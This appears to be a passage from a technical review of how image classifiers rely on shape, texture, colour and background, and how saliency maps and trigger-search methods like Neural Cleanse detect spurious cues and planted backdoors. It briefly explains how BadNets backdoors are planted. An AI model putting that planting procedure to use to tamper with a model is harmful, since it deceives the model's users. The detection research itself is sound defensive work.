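Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface detail of another. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, in 16 categories, from 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures. All four networks in the study had classified every source image correctly.

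The score is the percentage of answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

To test whether the architecture caused the texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time. Its top five labels included the correct one for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, although it had never trained on any. For a normally trained ResNet-50 tested on the repainted photographs, the figure was only 16.4%. The texture bias therefore comes largely from the training data.

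Later work found several problems with the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the textures also contain colour and pieces of outline. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, which gives texture an advantage in a network that averages evidence over the whole image. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

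Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks often recognised neither the shape's class nor the texture's. With all the labels available, the top answer matched the shape for 4% of the images and the texture for 21%. A ratio hides this, since a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%.

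Their own benchmark shows shape and texture in separate images and scores each by the rank $r$ of the correct label among all the labels:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

Texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The 0.49 may reflect the choice of classes as much as the network, because the shape images come from ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and the texture images from ten with distinctive textures, such as brain coral.

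Kim and colleagues also tested 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. Tests with the cue-conflict images indicated a strong shift towards shape (p = 0.00005), but tests with the new images indicated no significant shift (p = 0.49), and sensitivity to shape didn't rise. These networks were trained on ImageNet rather than CIFAR-10, so the link to Zhao and colleagues' patterns is indirect. Still, the results are a reason not to infer from a cleaner picture that a network relies more on shape.

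### Removing one cue at a time

Even flawless cue-conflict images would show only which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, and the network may not need that cue to classify ordinary images correctly. Suppose texture adds 3 to the logit of the class it indicates, shape adds 2, and no other class's logit exceeds 1. On cue-conflict images, the network always chooses the class indicated by texture. On ordinary images, the correct class still has the highest logit if you remove only texture (2 against at most 1) or only shape (3 against at most 1).

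Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. To disrupt the object's overall shape, they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6×6 grid also disrupted local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

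| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They conclude that ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape and has no inherent texture bias. The ranking was similar over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where average retained accuracy was 24% with local shape disrupted and 62% with texture reduced. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of classes. Zebra, corn and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

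However, the alterations weren't equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The table therefore compares losing about half of one cue with losing about four fifths of the other, so it can't show which cue ResNet-50 needs more.

Even without matched strengths, the results support the narrower conclusion that texture within small pieces of an image is not enough for the standard ResNet-50. Each piece of the shuffled 6×6 grid is about 37 pixels wide and keeps its texture intact, yet the network retained only 28% of its accuracy. (It retained 36% when the highest-scoring category counted as the answer, whatever its probability.) The seams between pieces may explain part of the drop. Modern training, which can include similar alterations, raised the figure to 62% without changing the architecture.

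Small patches contain a good deal of information about an image's class. Geirhos and colleagues report that BagNet-9, a modified ResNet-50 whose features each cover only 9×9 pixels, had the correct ImageNet label among its top five for 70.0% of images. A standard ResNet-50 also uses larger spatial arrangements.

Classifiers can rely on colour as well as shape and texture. Burgert and colleagues list "chain" among the classes with unusually strong reliance on colour. The "chain" pattern that scored 2.385 in Zhao and colleagues' experiment took its pixels from a photograph of a chain, so its colours may have contributed to that score. The balance also varies with the subject of the images. ResNet-50 networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images generally relied more on colour.

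### Changing the background

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues tested the effect of backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the images into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly. Accuracy fell to 82.3% when the new background came from another photograph of the same class, and to 76.3% when it came from a random class.

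The last two figures can be compared fairly because both kinds of image went through the same cutting and pasting. A misleading background therefore lowered accuracy by 6.0 percentage points. When tiles of background covered the object, accuracy was 17.8%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The same architecture trained only on the nine classes depended much more on backgrounds. Its accuracy fell by 14.3 points with random backgrounds, and it classified 43.6% of images correctly from the background alone. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference between the two networks.

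Results for individual objects and classes vary widely around these averages. Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. Karjauv found ImageNet classes for which, in every architecture tested, background cells gave the right label almost every time, even with the object covered. The responses often coincided with players and the court for "basketball", and seemed to come from military uniforms for "bearskin", the tall fur hat.

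Covering an object can also create evidence for it. In one photograph, cells on a spider's web gave the label "spider web", but several switched to "garden spider" when Karjauv covered the spider. The cover itself, rather than the web, seems to have caused the switch, because it happened again when Karjauv removed the spider with an image generator and then placed the same cover over the empty spot. Anyone testing for background reliance should therefore try more than one way of removing the object.

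### Which visual answers hold up

There is some evidence that saliency maps reflect how much a network relies on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, and it scored only about 15% when shown backgrounds alone. Its saliency maps highlighted more of the object than those of a normally trained network, as the accuracy tests would predict, but the published comparison covers only two images.

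Zhao and colleagues are right that the arrangement of pixels matters, since shuffling the image did so much damage. The best visual evidence is their finding that patterns made on textureless white canvases were, on average, about as predictive as the others. They also infer that networks remember more about shape, since their patterns lack fine texture. That doesn't follow, because a pattern can contain only the textures of its canvas. The shuffling experiment doesn't settle this either, because shuffling removed more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture.

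Universal perturbations correctly show that ResNet-50 is sensitive to fine detail, but their success rates overstate how much it relies on that detail. When the bilateral filter removed about half of the high-frequency energy in the photographs, the standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on the 16 categories. A perturbation with a limit of 32 sent 94% of images to the target class, but it did so by adding an extreme signal that real photographs don't contain.

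An analyst could also apply the alterations to the patterns themselves. If the "chain" pattern stops working in greyscale, it depends on colour. If it still works after its pieces are shuffled on a 6×6 grid, it doesn't depend on its overall outline, even if it looks like a chain.

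## Testing the methods on a network with a known planted feature

Nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary network relies on, so explanations can't be checked against one. Researchers can instead plant a feature during training, confirm that the network uses it, and test whether an explanation reveals it.

Some experimenters plant a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with a class in the training data but isn't part of the object, such as a hospital's text tag on the X-rays of one age group. Others plant a backdoor, often called a trojan, which makes the network output a chosen target class whenever a trigger pattern appears. In BadNets, a standard procedure, the experimenter stamps a small pattern on some training images and changes their labels to the target class. As Wang, Yao and colleagues point out in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), the network still does well on ordinary test images,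 so measuring accuracy on them won't reveal the backdoor.

Confirming a suspected cue is much easier than discovering an unknown one, as the four-pixel classifier shows. Adding the term $50\max(0,\, x_3 - 0.9)$ to its linear margin plants a trigger. The term is zero unless pixel 3 is nearly white, but a fully white pixel 3 adds 5, which makes any image an A because the linear margin is never below −2. When pixel 3 is white, the gradient is (2, −2, 50, 2), so the trigger dominates the map. At the B image (0.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3), the gradient is still (2, −2, 0, 2), the same as without the trigger.

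### Saliency maps of images that contain the cue

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network correctly classified 97% of pictures showing only sky or bamboo, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

They ran 15 attribution methods on 190 images and used SSIM to compare the maps with two answer keys. The first key marks the whole background and none of the animal. Against this key, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. The second key weights the background by the map that the same method produces when the animal is missing. Every method scored at least 0.78 against this key, and VarGrad, which had scored below 0.08 against the first key, scored highest at 0.98. A map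 that is dark almost everywhere can match a key made from another dark map, so the second key is too lenient to show that a method highlights the background.

In one study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw each network's predictions along with gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network. The median ratings for the three methods, in that order, were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal network and 2, 2 and 3 for a network that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the second network's maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants more firmly rejected a network trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

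None of this shows what the maps would look like for a network that ignores the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added that comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Their networks estimated children's age groups from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The planted cue was a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with one class.

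To verify that a network used the cue, they added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the label changed to the cue's class. They counted a network as reliant if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images matched a key that marks only the tag.

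| Method | Hand X-rays, reliant network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, reliant network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps of both the reliant and the normal networks mark the tag. For dogs, the normal network's gradient maps matched the key slightly better than the reliant network's. Many saliency methods highlight sharp edges, such as those of the tag, whatever the network has learned. SSIM also counts areas where both the map and the key are blank as matches, which raises all the scores.

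A bright tag in a saliency map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the tag. Someone who already suspects the tag can test it more directly, without a map, by pasting it onto other images and counting how many predicted labels change. None of the four methods reliably indicated that the network relied on the blurred background, even when the blur was present.

### When the cue is unknown

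Analysts often have only images without the cue. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues used untagged images to compare maps from networks that relied on the cue with maps from normal networks. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35–0.39 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the maps would not help anyone notice an unknown tag.

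The first three scores don't fully support that conclusion, since by the paper's own rule of thumb 0.2–0.4 is only weak similarity. The maps did differ, but maps from two normal networks trained from different starting weights might differ just as much. An analyst with a single network also has no second set of maps to compare.

Their user study is better evidence. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Only some were told about possible spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user specifies, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. The table shows the median recommendation on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

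| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Reliant network, not told | Reliant network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about the cues and used TCAV tended to reject the reliant network. TCAV tests only the concepts it is given, so it helped them confirm a cue they already knew about rather than discover one. Among participants who weren't told about the cues, each kind of explanation lowered the median rating of the reliant network from 4 to 3. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but influence functions lowered the normal network's rating by the same amount.

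### A marker that is no longer there

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written largely by an AI model, describes a small experiment in which a convolutional network learned to tell cats from cars using 300 CIFAR-10 images of each. A second network learned from the same images, but with a white 5×5 marker in the top-left corner of every car image.

The first network's accuracy hardly depended on the marker, at 86.5% on clean test images and 83.5% on marked ones. The second network was right on 98.0% of marked images but only 63.0% of clean ones, so it relied on the marker. Birchfield then counted how often each map's highest value fell in the marker's area, which covers 2.4% of the image.

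| Network | Test images | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | Marked | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | Clean | 56% | 92% |

On marked images, both methods confirm the cue without a false alarm. These results look better than those for tags, but a peak is easier to get right than a whole map, since a normal network's map can highlight a tag's edges and still peak elsewhere.

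On clean images, the maps highlight a corner with nothing unusual in it. This makes sense for the gradient map, because brightening the corner would start to create the marker and so change the score. The map correctly shows that the network is sensitive to the corner, but a viewer who takes it to show the evidence for "cat" would look in the corner and find nothing.

Grad-CAM is harder to interpret because its heatmap can be bright only where the feature maps respond, so something in the clean corner must activate them. One possible cause is the padding that convolutional layers usually add around an image, which can change a filter's response at the corners. Birchfield suggests that the network's computation is anchored to that spot, and that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector because averaging the gradients smooths out noise.

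Some hits may also come from blank heatmaps. If the ReLU sets a whole heatmap to zero, every pixel ties for the maximum, and common software then returns the first pixel, which is in the top-left corner, so the blank map would count as a hit. Repeating the experiment with the marker at the bottom right, and leaving out blank maps, would show whether this happened. The first network's maps of clean images would be another useful control, because they would show whether peaks land in the top-left corner even without the marker.

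If the result holds, it partly counters the pessimism about unknown cues. A single map that highlights an empty corner looks like a mistake, but anyone would be suspicious if 92% of maps highlighted the same corner. The marker's fixed position helped, because a tag in varying positions would not produce this pattern.

### Grouping the maps of a whole class

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) looks for such regularities automatically. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language.

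The analyst makes a saliency map for every image of interest, usually with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and sums neighbouring values to get a coarser grid. The analyst then measures how similar each pair of maps is and uses spectral clustering to find groups of maps that resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.

It does this with the eigenvalues of $D - W$, where $W$ contains the similarity of each pair of maps and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $W$. The number of eigenvalues close to zero suggests the number of groups. For example, suppose two maps highlight a corner and two highlight the object. If the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The jump after the second eigenvalue suggests two groups.

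*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts the method to larger datasets by plotting the results of the spectral analysis in two dimensions, so that an analyst can look for clusters by eye.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tests SpRAy with a planted cue. Half the handwritten zeros in the dataset were red, and all the other digits were white. The maps for the class "0" formed two clear clusters, which the paper interprets as zeros recognised by colour and zeros recognised by shape.

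However, a saliency method whose values depend on the pixel values could give red and white digits different maps even if the network ignored colour. Two useful controls are clustering the images themselves and running SpRAy on a network trained without the red digits. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the first control on a network that plays Atari games. Clustering the saliency maps with SpRAy isolated phases of play that they had previously found by hand, and these phases were less apparent when they clustered the game frames instead.

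It also helped that only half the zeros were red. If every zero had been red, the maps might have formed a single group, with nothing to suggest that colour mattered. SpRAy therefore works best when a cue affects only part of a class. A person still has to work out what the maps in a group have in common, then confirm it by adding or removing the cue.

### Recovering a trigger from the network

Class-level methods don't need an image that contains the trigger. Zhao and colleagues applied their pattern search to ResNet-50 networks with BadNets backdoors on CIFAR-10. They kept only 1% of the pixels, about ten, because a trigger should work even when it is very small.

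The search recovered patterns that resembled the planted trigger. The match was very close when the network had trained on unaltered images, but the recovered trigger was somewhat displaced when training had included random shifts, crops and flips. Some patterns also contained similar shapes elsewhere in the image. Zhao and colleagues suggest the network may have learned these from ordinary images.

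They planted a backdoor for each of the ten classes in turn. The recovered 1% patterns were highly predictive on average, unlike patterns of that size on a clean network (0.028). Patterns from the clean network also worked on backdoored networks, but not vice versa. This makes sense because a backdoored network still learns to recognise real airplanes, while a clean network is never trained on the trigger.

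This is good evidence that the search can recover simple triggers, but the task was easier than finding an unknown feature. Zhao and colleagues knew the triggers were small and set the pattern size accordingly. The canvas also has to contain the trigger's colours in the right places. Zhao and colleagues leave more complex triggers to future work.

### Neural Cleanse

Wang and colleagues' method, Neural Cleanse, needs neither a canvas nor a preset size. For each class, it searches for the smallest set of pixels, along with their colours, that turns images of all other classes into that class. It then compares the sizes across classes. If class $t$ has a planted trigger $T_t$, and $\delta_{\forall \to i}$ is the smallest change that turns every image into class $i$, they expect

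$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i \neq t}\, \delta_{\forall \to i}$$

The first inequality holds because the planted trigger is one way to produce class $t$. The second is an assumption that the other classes need much larger changes. On one traffic-sign network with a backdoor, the median size was 64.5 and the typical deviation from it was 13.2. The pattern for one class had a size of 16.1, about 3.7 deviations below the median, so the method flagged that class.

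Wang and colleagues report that the method was highly effective against two kinds of backdoor in networks that classify digits, traffic signs and faces. The simpler method of checking whether a network's ordinary mistakes favour one label consistently failed on their traffic-sign network. They note that the recovered trigger may look different from the planted one, because the search returns the smallest pattern that works and part of the planted trigger may be enough.

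Comparing classes provides a built-in control, but only if most classes have no backdoor and there are enough of them to establish a typical size. Two classes, as in the four-pixel classifier, are too few. The basic method can also miss a trigger that affects only some classes of image, which Wang and colleagues treat as a separate case. Triggers that change the whole image are also a problem because they aren't confined to a small set of pixels.

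### Twelve backdoors in one network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a harder test in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 backdoors in an ImageNet ResNet-50, which lowered its accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points. Four of the triggers were pasted patches, such as a smiley that makes the network output "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as jaguar fur. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which was meant to produce the label "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82–100% of test images and the objects on 31–43%.

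They first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained the patches, using the backdoored ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same patches. For each method, they measured the correlation between its map and the patch's outline. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. Five others, including the plain gradient, did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

A correct map scores worse on this measure if the network uses only part of the patch, such as the smiley's eyes. Occlusion may also have had an advantage because the patches were large and compact, and Casper and colleagues warn that it works less well on features that are small, very large or scattered. Even so, most of these methods didn't clearly beat a method that doesn't use the network at all, although they were given images in which the trigger was visible.

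They then tested nine methods that synthesise or search for features of a target class without using any images of the trigger. For each method, 100 people saw ten of its images per backdoor and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be correct 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time on average. No method revealed the style triggers.

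Class images made with a Fourier parameterisation, the standard approach, gave no compelling evidence of success. Those made with a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, were among the most helpful. The other leading methods made or selected patches that change how the network labels other images. TABOR, an extension of Neural Cleanse, was among the worst. Its developers had found that it could recover triggers of a few pixels but struggled with larger ones.

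Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe a competition on the same network in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. One team beat the 49% record with an improved patch generator. Entrants also tried to identify four secret triggers, all ordinary objects.

| Entry | What it produces | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Natural image patches | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Class images | 3 of 4 |
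| FEUD | A reconstructed trigger, redrawn by an image generator | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | A list of words | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from a trained generator | 4 of 4 |

Both entries that found all four compared the backdoored network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, ranks words by how much more sensitive the class score is to them in the backdoored network than in the clean one. This comparison removes ordinary features of the class, which would otherwise crowd out the trigger. Prototype Generation reports that maximising the logit tended to hide subtle features such as triggers behind the stronger natural features of the class, which may also explain why the standard class images did so badly.

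Methods from the benchmark and the competition together helped people identify every patch and object trigger, but the style triggers remain unsolved. Finding a planted trigger is still easier than finding an unknown flaw in a real network, where nobody knows whether a flaw exists. Casper and colleagues also note that planted associations tend to be unusually strong.

### Patterns that nobody planted

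A search for triggers can also succeed on a clean network. Zhao and colleagues point out that their class-wise patterns work much like triggers, and suggest that clean networks may have natural "backdoors". Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, use a stricter definition, under which a true trigger should have almost no effect unless someone has altered the network, while a universal perturbation exploits weaknesses that are already there.

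They measured how well triggers from earlier research meet this standard. One method's optimised trigger made a clean CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 assign the target class to 94.4% of images from other classes. It also worked on at least 95% of images with three other clean networks. A plain 5×5 white patch raised the rate of the target class by only 0.59 percentage points.

The effect of an optimised trigger grew quickly with its size limit. In another test on a clean ResNet-34, a limit of 8/255 raised the rate at which the network predicted the target class by 14 percentage points, 16/255 raised it by 70, and 32/255 by 90. A pattern that turns almost every image into one class is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a backdoor. But the effect also depended on the image collection, and on 50 ImageNet classes the first method's trigger worked on only 1.2% of images with a clean network. Wang and Zhao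 attribute this to the larger images.

Natural photographs can also act as triggers. Casper and colleagues searched for image patches that would turn one class into another on a ResNet-18 without planted backdoors. Between similar classes, 6.9% of the selected patches changed at least half the images to the target class, compared with 0.1% between clothing and traffic objects. One patch, a picture of a cat, made the network label envelopes as cartons, probably because cats often sit in the cartons it trained on.

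An unusually small pattern does not prove tampering, because clean classes differ widely in how well small patterns work. On Zhao and colleagues' clean ImageNet network, a pattern covering 3% of the image worked on about 59% of images for "ant" and 1% for "go-kart". A test that looks for outliers might therefore flag "ant" even though the network is clean.

The most useful control is to apply the pattern to several clean networks trained for the same task. If it works on them, no backdoor is needed to explain its effect. If it fails, the result is less conclusive, because patterns that nobody planted can also be specific to one set of weights, as the "sea lion" perturbations mostly were.

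The analyst must therefore also repeat the whole search on the clean networks, with the same settings and size limit. If their best patterns for that class need far more pixels to reach the same success rate, a planted trigger becomes a likely explanation. The analyst should also test random patches of the same size and contrast.

An analyst with access to the training images can look for the pattern directly. In a BadNets backdoor, it should appear on images whose labels don't match their content. A spurious cue should appear mostly in one class, on correctly labeled images. If a network retrained without the pattern doesn't respond to it, the original network learned the response from the images that contained it, whether somebody planted the pattern or it was there by accident.
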